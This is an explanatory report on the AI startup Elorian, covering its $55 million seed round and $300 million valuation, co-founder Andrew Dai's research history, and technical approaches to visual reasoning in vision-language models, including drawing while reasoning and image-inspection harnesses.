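# Elorian, the visual-reasoning company Andrew Dai launched with $55 million

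## The company and its April 2026 launch

Elorian, an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, launched publicly on 9 April 2026 after some months of hiring and raising money in private. It had raised $55 million at a valuation of $300 million but had no product. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026), co-founder Andrew Dai believes that the big AI labs' models have the intelligence of a three-year-old when interpreting pictures. Elorian wants to build models that can draw conclusions from images and video, beyond naming the things in them. Dai doubts that more work on text-centred models will achieve this.

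Dai, the chief executive, spent nearly 14 years at Google, in the research groups Google Brain and DeepMind. Co-founder Yinfei Yang came from Apple, where he worked on models that handle both images and text. The third co-founder, Seth Neel, was a professor at Harvard. Press coverage sometimes omits Neel, but Dai introduced "Yinfei and Seth" as co-founders in his launch post on X, according to Blockchain News.

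### The seed round and who joined it

Elorian raised the $55 million in a seed round, a young company's first sizeable sale of shares to investors. Seed money pays for staff and development when a company usually has little or nothing to sell. Elorian's round was very large. Most of the comparison figures for seed rounds in Simplify's *Elorian*, a job site's profile of the company, are between $2 million and $3.3 million. The $300 million valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the $55 million.

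The venture capital firms Striker Venture Partners, Menlo Ventures and Altimeter Capital led the round together. WSGR, the law firm that advised Elorian on the deal, listed the investment firm 49 Palms and "prominent AI researchers" among the other participants and said the money would fund research and development. The best known of those researchers is Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and Dai's former boss.

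Sources disagree on whether the chipmaker NVIDIA backed Elorian. Elorian's launch text, *Building the foundation of visual reasoning*, does not mention NVIDIA, and neither does WSGR. Three days after the launch, Chowdhry (2026) gave the same list of backers, without NVIDIA, in *Elorian AI*, as did The Neuron's June newsletter issue, *Elorian wants to fix AI's toddler vision*. Roko's Basilisk's newsletter interview with Dai, *What If AI Could Actually See?*, and Fast Company Middle East's *This new AI model thinks in images, not just words* both include NVIDIA among the backers.

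These accounts don't really conflict. Elorian wrote "and others" after 49 Palms, and WSGR wrote "other investors", so neither claimed to give a full list. NVIDIA probably invested, though the evidence is press reporting, not Elorian's announcement. The investment firm 500 Global probably invested too, but the evidence is also a press report, from Fast Company Middle East, which found the firm in PitchBook, a database of private deals.

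### How current models handle pictures

Elorian hopes to overtake existing vision-language models, which take images and text as input and usually answer in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a shelf and ask how many bottles are on it. One part of the model turns the picture into long lists of numbers, and the language part then processes those numbers along with the question. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and the current ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept pictures.

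Models of this kind begin with pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which they learn to predict missing or upcoming pieces of an enormous collection of text, and often images. They are then fine-tuned, or trained further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, to fit a particular use. In 2015, Dai co-wrote an early paper on combining the two stages. Elorian has put off pretraining but will do it eventually. Dai told Lorica (2026), in *Reasoning Doesn't Start With Language*, that the company's work spans data, changes to the model's architecture and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

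Writing out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer, has helped models a great deal with mathematics and code. Dai explained in the interview with Roko's Basilisk that teachers want to see the steps in homework, if only to check that nobody cheated with a calculator, so the text that models learn from is full of worked reasoning. Very little of the data records people reasoning visually. A child counting twenty balls will point at each one to keep track of which are done, but Dai told The Neuron that training data of that sort barely exists online.

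Elorian bases its diagnosis on this. At the launch, it wrote that today's models first translate what they see into language and then reason over the text. The company considers this process fragile and prone to hallucination (the confident invention of things that are not there). This account is loose, because the language part of a model receives the picture as numbers, not as a written description. But the models do then reason mostly in words, and some things are hard to describe in words. On The Neuron's podcast, Dai gave the London metro map and a tangled USB cord as examples.

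The usual way to test whether Dai is right is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Once the questions circulate online, they leak into training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Dai therefore wants benchmarks to carry expiry dates.

Dai told Lorica that he distinguishes the traditional problems of computer vision from what he calls complex visual tasks. The traditional problems are detecting an object, recognising it and tracing its outline. A rabbit can do these things, because it has to know whether an approaching animal is a lion or another rabbit. The complex tasks can seem trivial to an adult, such as counting the 12 buttons on a coat or the people in a crowded room.

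### From a board game to a company

Dai developed his doubts about the models by testing them on everyday images. The fullest account is a profile in the newsletter Unicorner, published on 22 June 2026 and reprinted by Simplify. In the summer of 2025, after a board game with friends or colleagues, Dai photographed the board and asked several frontier models to work out a player's score and count the resources shown. They did poorly, both on this and on a New York Times crossword. He then showed them a picture of a bar and asked which drinks were there, how many of each there were, and what needed refilling, and they did poorly on that as well.

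Dai later told Roko's Basilisk that one of the games was 7 Wonders, and that the model he asked about it made up points, cards and resources. He also said that models usually miscount the bottles or glasses on a bar when he asks, sometimes by three or four and sometimes by ten.

These stories are not controlled tests. They come from Dai, who now sells a solution to the problem, and there is no tally of how often the models got it right. The first stories also concern models from mid-2025. They do explain why he started the company, and he has kept making the same complaint as the models have improved. In August 2026 he told Lorica that his team regularly tries the current models, including Anthropic's Fable, and that the models still can't accurately count 13 people in a room.

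When Dai was working on Google's language models, many people argued that AI would need vision, or even a body, to become generally intelligent. He was unconvinced, because people who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone else. He told Roko's Basilisk that he changed his mind because he saw text-based reasoning improve rapidly in mathematics and code with almost no effect on how well models reasoned about pictures.

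Dai has given two reasons for not doing this work at Google, which has far more money and computing power than any start-up. He told Roko's Basilisk that decisions on Gemini, Google's main family of models, had become conservative because they affected a few thousand people and many millions of dollars of computing. He told Fast Company Middle East that Google was concentrating its computing power on a few areas, including code generation, and leaving less for research on visual reasoning. Both reasons are plausible, and both are also what a founder would tell investors who worry that Google might do the same thing.

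A coworker put Dai in touch with Yang, and the two quickly agreed to work together. According to Unicorner, Dai left Google around Thanksgiving, in late November 2025, Yang followed in December, and they incorporated Elorian that month. Latent Space, another newsletter whose article Simplify reprints, wrote on 29 October 2026 that Dai had left Google "this year", which would mean 2026. Unicorner's version is better because it sets out the events month by month and agrees with Built In's company listing, *Elorian AI, Inc*, which gives 2025 as the founding year. In January 2026, The Information also published *Former Google, Apple Researchers Raising $50 Million for New Visual AI Startup*, a headline that indicates Dai had already left Google.

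After funding talks in January, Elorian launched in April 2026 with $55 million, slightly more than the reported target. Dustin Tran joined in June from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

At launch, Elorian listed 12 people, including its three founders, and Built In has since put the staff at 18. For comparison, Dai told Roko's Basilisk that about 30 people worked on pretraining PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, when he helped lead that work.

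### What Elorian said it would build

In its launch text, Elorian promised to combine "multimodal training" (training on several kinds of material together, such as pictures and words) with new architectures for reasoning. Most models treat an image as a fixed input. Elorian's models, which Dai calls visual thinking models, are meant to interact with the image and alter it while they work on a problem. The company distinguished them from the image and video generators that were already popular, arguing that a model's ability to generate a convincing picture of an engine does not mean it can work out whether the engine would run.

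Elorian intended its technology to help engineers refine designs, such as making an engine lighter or a wing quieter. It was also meant to help robots cope with unfamiliar places, help medical researchers understand diseases better, and make satellite images useful for weather monitoring, disaster response and farming. Dai told Bloomberg Law about uses in architecture, the car industry and robotics. Chowdhry quoted him calling visual reasoning "the next biggest problem in AI".

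A start-up of a dozen people can't serve all of those fields at once, and in later interviews Dai said more about where it might begin. His most concrete example is mechanical engineering. He told The Neuron about a team that spends 200 to 300 hours modifying a single component in design software. He suggested to Fast Company Middle East that the model could draft a part, test it in a physics simulation, find the flaws and revise the draft repeatedly, without an engineer redrawing it by hand. The idea is attractive but demanding, because the model would have to get clearances and stresses right, not just count the cups on a table.

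By October, according to 林 (2026) in *Elorian AI 推首款模型 Glimpse AI 圖像推理突破僅理解限制*, Elorian was aiming first at rather different customers, organisations that hold large amounts of video: robotics companies, scientific laboratories, and media and creative businesses. This looks like a sensible retreat, because a video archive already exists, a customer can check a caption or a flagged clip in seconds, and a mistake does much less harm than one in an engine. Dai gave Latent Space a similarly modest example, deciding whether a video a user has uploaded breaks a platform's rules.

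In June, when Elorian still had no product, Unicorner reported that the company planned to offer an API by the end of 2026, which would let other companies' software send requests to its model and get answers back. Elorian expected its first income to come from selling that access, mainly to technical teams whose products depend on understanding images. Tools built around the model might follow later. The company was already talking to possible customers about pilot projects.

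Elorian released its first model, Glimpse, on 16 October 2026, six months after the launch. 林 reported that the company next aims to have the world's best visual reasoning model by 2027, perhaps one that can control a robot.

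## Why investors valued a company without a product at $300 million

Elorian's investors paid $55 million for newly issued shares, and the $300 million valuation follows from how much of the company those shares represented. Roko's Basilisk states that the $300 million is a post-money valuation, which means it includes the new cash. The two sides had therefore agreed that Elorian was worth $245 million before the investment, and the investors received 18.3% of the company. If the $300 million had excluded the new money, they would have received 15.5%.

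Elorian raised $55 million, about twenty times the $2 million to $3 million that is usual at its stage, according to TechCrunch's July interview *How Elorian AI pulled off a $300M pre-seed valuation with Andrew Dai* (2026). AI companies tend to raise more than others, but this is a lot even for them. Perceptic, which automates drug discovery, raised $12 million in May 2026, according to Fortune's *seed funding* page. Dream, whose models design buildings, raised $17 million in October (Dina, 2026, *Ex-Palantir founders raise $17M for Dream's AI building design models*).

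A background at Google DeepMind doesn't by itself explain Elorian's valuation. In September 2025, Fortune reported that another group of former DeepMind researchers had raised a $5 million seed round for a company offering AI that designs algorithms.

Elorian had no product or sales, so its investors were betting on a plan and the future work of 12 people. Not counting the new money, they valued the company at about $20 million per person. The best evidence they had was the team's previous work.

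### The 2015 paper

Dai's best-known work is *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, a 2015 paper he wrote at Google with Quoc Le. They tried to make a type of neural network called an LSTM easier to train. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, so it can in principle use word order, but training on long documents was unstable. Making the network slightly larger could cause training to fail altogether, and many people who sorted documents by topic or sentiment preferred simple methods that ignored word order.

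Dai and Le tried two ways of first training the network on unlabelled text. In one, the network predicted the next word. In the other, called an autoencoder, it converted a whole document into a single list of numbers and then had to reproduce the document from that list. Neither method needs human labelling, because the text contains the right answers. Dai and Le then used the trained network as the starting point for training on a labelled task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable.

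Their clearest result came from IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. An LSTM without pretraining misclassified 13.5% of the test reviews. Pretraining it to predict the next word cut the error to 7.64%, and pretraining it as an autoencoder cut it to 7.24%, slightly below the previous best of 7.42%.

Another of their results looks more important in hindsight. Pretraining the autoencoder on 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon lowered its error on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews from 20.3% to 16.7%. The Amazon reviews had no labels for the task, and text like that is easy to get in enormous quantities.

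The anonymous reviews of *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* on its NeurIPS page are mostly positive. One reviewer thought the paper "destined to have impact", while another pointed out that the autoencoder itself was not new. Dai and Le replied that their contribution was the evidence that pretraining helps. They argued that it works because the network learns to retain a document's key words, which most labelled tasks depend on. It would not help, they said, if the task were to count the words in a document.

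Counting is now Dai's favourite example of what AI models get wrong in pictures. Counting bottles is a different task from counting words, but in both cases pretraining helps only if it preserves the information the task needs. Elorian makes a version of the same argument in its complaint about training data.

Dai and Le also tried their method on pictures. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, and fed each image to a two-layer network one row of pixels at a time. Pretraining the network to predict the next row cut its error from 26% to 18%. The autoencoder, which had done best on the IMDB reviews, hardly helped. Networks designed for images were still more accurate, so the experiment had little bearing on computer vision. But it shows that Dai was interested in pretraining on images a decade before he founded Elorian.

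Three years later, Howard and Ruder made the idea much more useful in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). They credited Dai and Le with first proposing to fine-tune a language model, but criticised the method for needing millions of documents from the same field as the task. Howard and Ruder instead pretrained on 28,595 general Wikipedia articles and improved the fine-tuning. With 100 labelled IMDB reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, their model matched one trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews.

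OpenAI released its first GPT model a few months after that. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* and named these two papers as the closest earlier work. They replaced the LSTM with a transformer, a newer design that handles long passages better, and beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 tasks. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the model "builds on the approach introduced in" Dai and Le's paper.

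OpenAI did acknowledge the paper publicly. According to TechCrunch's interview, OpenAI also called it the "recipe for ChatGPT", which is stronger than anything OpenAI wrote in 2018. ChatGPT also needed the transformer, general text and far more computing, none of which were in Dai and Le's paper. GPT used next-word prediction instead of the paper's autoencoder, which had performed better on IMDB.

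### Larger models and larger teams

Dai's later work at Google was mostly about scale. He was one of three equal first authors of *GLaM* (Du, Huang et al., 2021), which introduced a language model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. It had about seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time.

GLaM needed relatively little computation for its size because it used only about 8% of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its design is called a mixture of experts. In every second layer, the researchers replaced the one large component of an ordinary model with 64 of the same size, called experts. For each token, a small gating network selected the two most suitable experts and left the other 62 switched off. Training took 456 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3, and GLaM still scored better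 on average across 29 language tasks.

Roko's Basilisk describes GLaM as Google's first mixture-of-experts language model. Du and colleagues don't make that claim, and they list earlier models of the kind, including Switch-C, which was larger than GLaM. Their advance was to get good results from such a model without fine-tuning, using few or no examples of a task.

The work on data may be the part of GLaM most relevant to Elorian. The team trained a classifier to recognise web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites, and used it to filter the rest of the web. They concluded that quality still matters more than quantity, even for very large models. Dai later helped lead pretraining for PaLM 2, then led the data work for Gemini. Those two roles are known from Dai's own account and press reports, whereas anyone can look up who wrote the papers. This experience is useful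 if, as Dai thinks, missing data is the main obstacle to visual reasoning.

Dai's published record is still mostly about text, so Yang's matters more than the press coverage suggests. At Google, Yang co-wrote the 2021 paper on ALIGN, a model that learned to match images with descriptions by training on more than a billion web images and their accompanying text. At Apple, Yang co-wrote the 2024 paper on MM1, a family of models that take both images and text. The paper examined which mix of data and design works best in pretraining. Neel's research is further from vision and concerns privacy, fairness and how to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

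Dai told Roko's Basilisk that he left Google partly because of how large its AI projects had become. Two people wrote the 2015 paper and about ten worked on GLaM, while Gemini later involved thousands. He also wanted to build a model that puts vision first, which he considered a different direction from the one the leading labs were taking.

Dai's complaints about Google were good news for investors, because if Google was cautious and busy with code, a small company would have some time without much competition from it. But Fast Company Middle East reported that Google DeepMind is also funding research on models that reason over images. Dai doesn't seem to have counted on much of a head start. He told TechCrunch that he raised money quickly to avoid falling behind, because new models sometimes come out every two weeks.

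### How the price reached $300 million

In TechCrunch's *The founder that left Google and secured a $300M pre-seed valuation* (2026), Dai said he originally set out to raise $50 million, his estimate of what the computing and data for a world-class model would cost. He had no target valuation, and the result surprised him. Several investors competed to put money in, he said, and the price rose.

Dai also said he turned down offers at higher valuations, some of which included more money. He preferred investors who accepted that an AI company may earn nothing for some time while it builds its models, and who could help with hiring and getting chips. This account is flattering to him, and the other bidders haven't confirmed it. But it is believable, because a higher valuation means the next investors will expect more progress.

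The pitch was difficult. Dai had to explain that existing benchmarks hide how poor models are at visual reasoning. His example was ARC-AGI, a well-known set of grid puzzles on which models had been improving. He said its pictures were 32 or 64 pixels a side, far too few to show what is in a fridge. Investors with a technical background, such as Jeff Dean and NVIDIA, understood quickly, but others needed a simpler account of the company's direction.

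Dai spoke of NVIDIA as a shareholder in this interview, which largely settles whether the chipmaker invested. He described its investment as fairly small so far. NVIDIA can also lend engineers to make Elorian's models run better on its chips and help the company buy those chips. For a start-up, this help may be worth more than the money.

Dai also planned for Elorian to begin with post-training, all the training that comes after pretraining, using a model that somebody else had already pretrained. He said this costs only a few million dollars and gets a company to its first customers sooner.

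### What $55 million buys in computing

Renting a thousand chips for a year, at an illustrative $2.50 an hour each, costs $21.9 million. If Elorian spent its entire $55 million this way, it could rent about 2,500 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. At $5 an hour, it could rent half as many.

Elorian has needed far fewer so far. A small team built Glimpse on several hundred GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, according to 林, who relied on the company's account. If Elorian rented 500 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each for the six months between its launch and the model's release, the bill would have been about $5.5 million, a tenth of the round. This rough guess is consistent with Dai's "few million dollars".

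Pretraining is where the costs climb, though they vary enormously:

| Model | Computing for training | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first GPT (2018) | 8 GPUs for a month | About $14,000 at $2.50 an hour |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million chip-hours | $5.6 million at $2 an hour, by DeepSeek's calculation |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not published | More than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |

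DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, counted only the cost of its model's final training run and left out the research and failed experiments before it, so the true cost was much higher. Google trained the largest version of its GLaM model on 1,024 of its own TPU chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, $55 million would rent that many chips for about two and a half years, and today's chips are faster.

Elorian can probably afford to pretrain a respectable model of its own once, if it is efficient and little goes wrong, but not repeatedly at the scale of Google or OpenAI. Research usually involves several failures before a success.

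Salaries may cost as much as chips. If each of Elorian's 18 employees costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, and the company keeps 500 chips running, it spends about $20 million a year, and the $55 million would last two years and nine months. In the summer, when he had 13 employees, Dai hoped to double or triple that number within six months. If it tripled to 39 and the company ran 1,000 chips, the money would run out in about 16 months. Growing that fast would be hard without raising more money soon, but Dai also told TechCrunch that Elorian was not planning an immediate Series A, the round that normally follows the seed.

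### What other researchers' start-ups raised

Fast Company Middle East called Elorian's valuation modest next to those of other companies building AI for the physical world. It named Physical Intelligence, a robotics company co-founded by former DeepMind researcher Karol Hausman, and World Labs, which Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded to work on three-dimensional space. The comparison makes Elorian's valuation look more modest than it was, because Physical Intelligence was more than a year old when it raised the sum used in the comparison, and World Labs already had a product, Marble, which generates 3D environments that users can move through.

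Two other companies are closer comparisons. General Intuition works with video game clips, and *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* (Riley, 2026) reports on its negotiations. Emulate's founders worked on Genie, DeepMind's model for simulating environments, and *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) covers its plans for a seed round. Because talks can fail, both figures show only what investors were prepared to discuss.

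| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elorian | April 2026 | $55 million | $300 million | Completed, with no product |
| Physical Intelligence | November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion | Completed |
| World Labs | February 2026 | $1 billion | – | Completed, with a product |
| General Intuition | June 2026 | $300 million | $2 billion | In talks |
| Emulate | September 2026 | Up to $700 million | – | In talks |

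The closest match in valuation is a company building AI to solve hard mathematical problems, which Holmes, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo reported was seeking the same amount in *Stanford Math PhD's AI Startup Targets $300 Million Valuation*. It seems that a small group of well-regarded researchers could by then reasonably ask for around $300 million, whatever their subject. If Emulate's talks succeeded, Elorian's valuation would look low by comparison.

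The $300 million valuation could still be wrong. Investors look at each other's prices when they set their own, so several high valuations in a row may all reflect the same optimism.

### Whether it was a reasonable bet

The history of the 2015 paper should worry investors a little. Dai and Le had the right idea early, at one of the richest companies in the world, but OpenAI got most of the benefit because it combined the idea with a better architecture and more computing power. Elorian could likewise prove that models should reason in images, only for Google or OpenAI to do the same with far more chips.

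Investing in a company for its people is also risky, because they can leave. Dai told TechCrunch that Elorian's pay is competitive with that of other AI labs but can't match the best packages at companies such as Meta. And he is a first-time chief executive whose only earlier start-up experience was six months at the software company Autonomy after his first degree.

If Elorian disappoints, investors in its next round may value it at less than $300 million. This is called a down round, and it sharply reduces the existing owners' share. A week before Dai appeared on TechCrunch's podcast *Build Mode*, the investor Charles Hudson discussed there what happens when a start-up raises too much too soon, and why the bigger danger may be that nobody offers a new round at all.

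However, a seed investment can be worthwhile even if the company is more likely to fail than succeed. If Elorian sold another 20% of itself in each of two later rounds, the seed investors' 18.3% stake would shrink to 11.7%. That stake would be worth about $657 million, twelve times what they paid, if Elorian became worth $5.6 billion, like Physical Intelligence. They would need a one-in-twelve chance of this to break even on average if every other outcome left them with nothing. Many other outcomes would leave them with something, since a larger company might buy Elorian just for its staff.

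Investors had made a similar bet on Mistral, a Paris AI company started by researchers from DeepMind and Meta. Fortune reported in June 2023 that it had raised $113 million a month after its founding, without a product. By September 2025 its investors valued it at €11.7 billion. Mistral shows that such a large outcome is possible, but one success proves little because people tend to forget the companies that folded.

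Investors expect to do better than break even, because they lock up their money for years. To triple it on average, they would need a one in four chance of a $5.6 billion outcome. For a company with 12 employees and no model, one in twelve seems fair and one in four seems generous, so the price was probably somewhat high but not foolish. At either of these odds, an investor could pay it while believing that Elorian would most likely fail.

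## Elorian's design, a model that makes images while it reasons

Elorian's investors were also betting on Dai's technical argument that models do badly with pictures because they work through problems in words. He wants to build a model that draws and edits pictures as it reasons. Whether this would help depends on where an ordinary model goes wrong between receiving a photograph and giving an answer.

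### How a picture enters a vision-language model

Muse Glimmer is a typical vision-language model. According to NVIDIA (2026), it has 29.6 billion parameters, accepts text and images, and answers in text. An encoder processes the images, and the rest of the model is a transformer like those behind text-only chatbots.

The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches, in this case 14 pixels wide. Three numbers record the colour of each pixel, so a patch is 588 numbers. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (another list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from the others, so one that started as a patch of brown glass can come to represent the neck of a beer bottle on the top shelf.

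The model then places these vectors alongside the user's question. This works because a language model also represents words as vectors. It splits text into tokens, from a vocabulary of 202,048 in Muse Glimmer's case, and looks up a vector for each one. The transformer therefore receives a question about a photograph as one row of vectors, up to 4,096 of them from the photograph. It generates its answer one token at a time and can use the whole row, including the vectors from the photograph, to produce each one.

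The model doesn't have to describe the picture in words at any point in this process, though accounts of Elorian often get this wrong. Fast Company Middle East wrote that models like Gemini create a detailed description of an image and then reason about the description. The same article correctly adds in brackets that Gemini "projects vision into a shared latent space", meaning that pictures and words become vectors of the same kind.

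A text description would lose much more of the image than the vectors do. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, but an image vector can take any value, so it can represent positions and textures that have no word. A model working from a caption would lose anything the caption left out, while a model working from vectors may still be able to use a detail that seemed unimportant at first when it writes its hundredth word.

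The written reasoning, however, is verbal. An ordinary model can write that there are four bottles on the left, but it can't put a cross on each bottle it has counted.

The encoder loses some detail too. If each vector stands for one patch, 4,096 vectors cover a square picture 896 pixels wide. A 12-megapixel phone photograph contains about 61,000 patches, so the model has to shrink the photograph or merge patches, and each vector then covers a square of the original about 54 pixels wide. Small objects at the back of a bar can disappear this way.

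In *Clipstral*, Csákány (2026) tested encoders on small details in high-resolution images. When given the full image, every encoder scored within 10 points of chance. These were fairly small models that match pictures with text, not chatbots, but a chatbot needs a component that does a similar job.

A model can therefore fail because its encoder lost the detail, or because it reasoned badly about detail the encoder kept. Dai's argument is mainly about bad reasoning. If lost detail is the bigger problem, having the model look at the photograph again more closely may be enough to fix it.

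### Dai's case for drawing

Dai thinks that prompting a model to write out its steps brought out a skill it had already learned from the worked answers in its training data. In his view, reasoning developed in words because there was no similar store of visual steps. He told Roko's Basilisk that visual reasoning is not even at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

His remedy is a model that can "natively generate and edit images as part of reasoning". On The Neuron's podcast, he compared this to a visual scratchpad. People do something similar when they picture a sofa in their living room before buying it.

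Dai wants a single model to both reason and generate images. A language model that used a separate image generator would have to describe each picture it needed in words and then interpret the result, and he expects meaning to be lost in the process. A single model could pass its internal representations directly from one step to the next.

Other companies have reached the same conclusion. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) introduced a 19-billion-parameter model that processes and generates text, images and video in a single network. Reka released the model as a research preview on 5 October 2026, eleven days before Elorian released Glimpse. Reka argues that handing work from one model to another takes time, and that each specialist model receives only a narrow request instead of the full context.

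But a model that can make images doesn't necessarily reason with them. In a session that Reka published, Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it and animates the scene at the user's request, though it plans all of this in written sentences.

If recordings of visual working hardly exist, as Dai argues, Elorian doesn't have them either. Reinforcement learning, which he lists among the company's methods, is one way around this, because Elorian could reward right answers and let the model learn which drawings help. It could also make artificial examples. A program can easily draw every step of a route through a maze, but making good examples of someone counting glasses in a crowded bar would be much harder.

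### A wheelchair in a hallway

Dai's best example is an architect who needs to picture a wheelchair moving through the gaps in a floor plan. Suppose the route to the bathroom follows two long hallways, each 90 cm wide, that meet at a right angle, and the wheelchair is 70 cm wide and 120 cm long.

An ordinary model encodes the plan and starts writing. It might calculate that a 70 cm wide chair has 20 cm to spare in 90 cm wide hallways, and answer that the chair can pass. That answer is wrong because the chair fits along both hallways but gets stuck turning the corner. Halfway through the turn, the available width for a 120 cm long chair is 90 × √2 − 120 ÷ 2, or about 67 cm, which is less than the chair's 70 cm width.

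A model of the kind Dai describes would draw the chair at the front door, then redraw it a little further along each time until it overlapped a wall. It could then widen the hallways in the plan and try again. The chair would just get round if each hallway were 92 cm wide.

This method is attractive because the collision shows up in the drawing, so the model doesn't have to identify the corner in advance. An architect sliding a paper wheelchair across the plan would find the collision the same way.

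The drawing would have to be very accurate, though. The chair is less than 3 cm too wide, so at one pixel per centimetre, a model that misplaced a wall by three pixels could get the answer wrong. The formula avoids this problem, so a model that checks the corner will do better with a line of trigonometry than with a picture, and today's models are very good at trigonometry.

### Other ways to think with images

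*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that let a model go back to a picture or change it while reasoning. Generating new images is only one of these methods.

**Calling tools.** A model can use outside software to crop a picture, enlarge part of it or measure a distance. In the wheelchair example, it might measure both hallways and zoom in on the corner. Two such systems are DeepEyes, which uses cropping, and Chain-of-Focus, which learns when to zoom. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tools for enlarging regions and reading pixel colours. The model's accuracy on 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines rose from 41.0% to 63.2%.

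Each call takes time, because the model has to stop, wait for the result and process another picture. *Beyond the Eye* (2026) criticises these methods for that overhead. A tool also can't do anything its makers didn't provide for.

A model can instead write code that draws on the image, alters it or rebuilds the scene. The code could represent the hallways and the wheelchair as rectangles and test every angle of the turn. Code is probably the best method for this problem.

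The most impressive recent results come from games, where models write programs that imitate the game and use them to plan. According to the comparison by Han and colleagues, a system called Tycho used this method to get a perfect score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual games. The drawback is that the model must first convert what it sees into exact shapes and rules, which is easy for a floor plan with printed dimensions but is most of the difficulty in a photograph of a messy bar.

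Elorian's approach also has a short research history. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, a 2025 paper, trained the model Chameleon-7B to draw pictures of its reasoning steps alongside the text. The model achieved more than 90% accuracy on mazes and on a printer-installation task. *Reversing the Flow* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which the model makes an enhanced version of the original picture and then answers using both versions.

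Free-form drawing is more flexible than a fixed set of tools, but it takes a lot of computing and can go wrong. Su and colleagues point out that a model working out how to move a sofa into a room would do better to measure the doorway than to simulate the whole manoeuvre. They are more optimistic about planning in general, and argue that a physically impossible plan leads to a visibly nonsensical picture, which alerts the model to its mistake. This check can fail with objects such as I-beams and wheelchairs, because an image generator can show a wheelchair fitting through a narrow gap by drawing it slightly smaller, and the picture will still look sensible.

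A model can also reason about an image in hidden vectors, without producing words or pictures. Researchers add special tokens with no fixed meaning and train the model to use them for whatever helps it answer. With these tokens, the model can process the whole image again and encode it in a way that suits the question. The training requires no example drawings, so it avoids the data shortage that worries Dai. In one experiment, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning on a range of visual tasks.

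Hidden vectors may take less computation than drawings because the model doesn't have to work out the colour of every pixel. But people can't read the vectors, so it is hard to find out why an answer was wrong.

### What Elorian has disclosed

Elorian has said more about its goals than about how its models work. Dai has committed to a single model that generates and edits images, and Fast Company Middle East reported that its architecture treats visual data and language equally. He also told Roko's Basilisk that older computer vision tools, such as those that detect or outline objects, could make the final answer more reliable. His plan therefore involves more than the slogan of thinking in images suggests, and is probably better as a result.

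Descriptions of the design vary. Fast Company Middle East wrote that Elorian's models will form "a detailed 3D internal map" of an image, which sounds more like hidden vectors than like drawing and editing pictures. The same article later contrasts World Labs, which works on three-dimensional space, with work on 2D images. The phrase about a 3D map is the reporter's, so it may not describe the design precisely.

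Elorian hasn't published a design that outsiders could reproduce. Dai hasn't publicly specified how the model produces its images, how detailed they are or how many it makes for a typical question. He also hasn't specified how often it draws instead of answering in words or calling a tool. These choices will largely determine what the model costs to run and whether any improvement comes from drawing.

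### VISTA and the value of a second look

VISTA, which Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in October 2026, is the best evidence that existing models might not need Elorian's remedy. VISTA is a harness, or software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated looks at an image. It contains no trained model of its own.

They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player finishes and how many actions this takes compared with people playing for the first time.

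VISTA saves every frame of the game. The model can call up any earlier frame, enlarge part of it, compare it with others or read exact pixel colours. It also keeps two files of notes. With VISTA, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 finished all 25 games and scored 100, up from 40.68 in the benchmark's official set-up. It used 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human players.

The two Opus scores are not a clean comparison, because the model ran at a higher reasoning effort with VISTA. Han and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because they added one improvement at a time:

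| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official version, with each frame as a grid of numbers | 13.33 |
| Pictures instead of grids | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Two files of notes | 70.05 |
| Saved frames that the model can inspect | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel colours | 99.00 |

These results partly support Dai. The model's score rose by 34 points when it got pictures instead of numbers, and by another 24 when it could go back to earlier pictures. Encoding an image once and then thinking in words does seem to work poorly. But the model reasoned entirely in words and never generated an image. It needed better access to the pictures it had already seen, and with that it got a nearly perfect score.

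The finished system may not have needed pictures. When Han and colleagues put the grids of numbers back, performance was about the same, with slightly more actions. Pictures helped a great deal when the model had a poor memory but hardly at all once it had a good one.

A result from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on a semi-private set of games when it could carry forward only its own notes. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Because these games were semi-private, there is less concern that the model had seen them in training than with VISTA's public games, which might have been in the models' training data.

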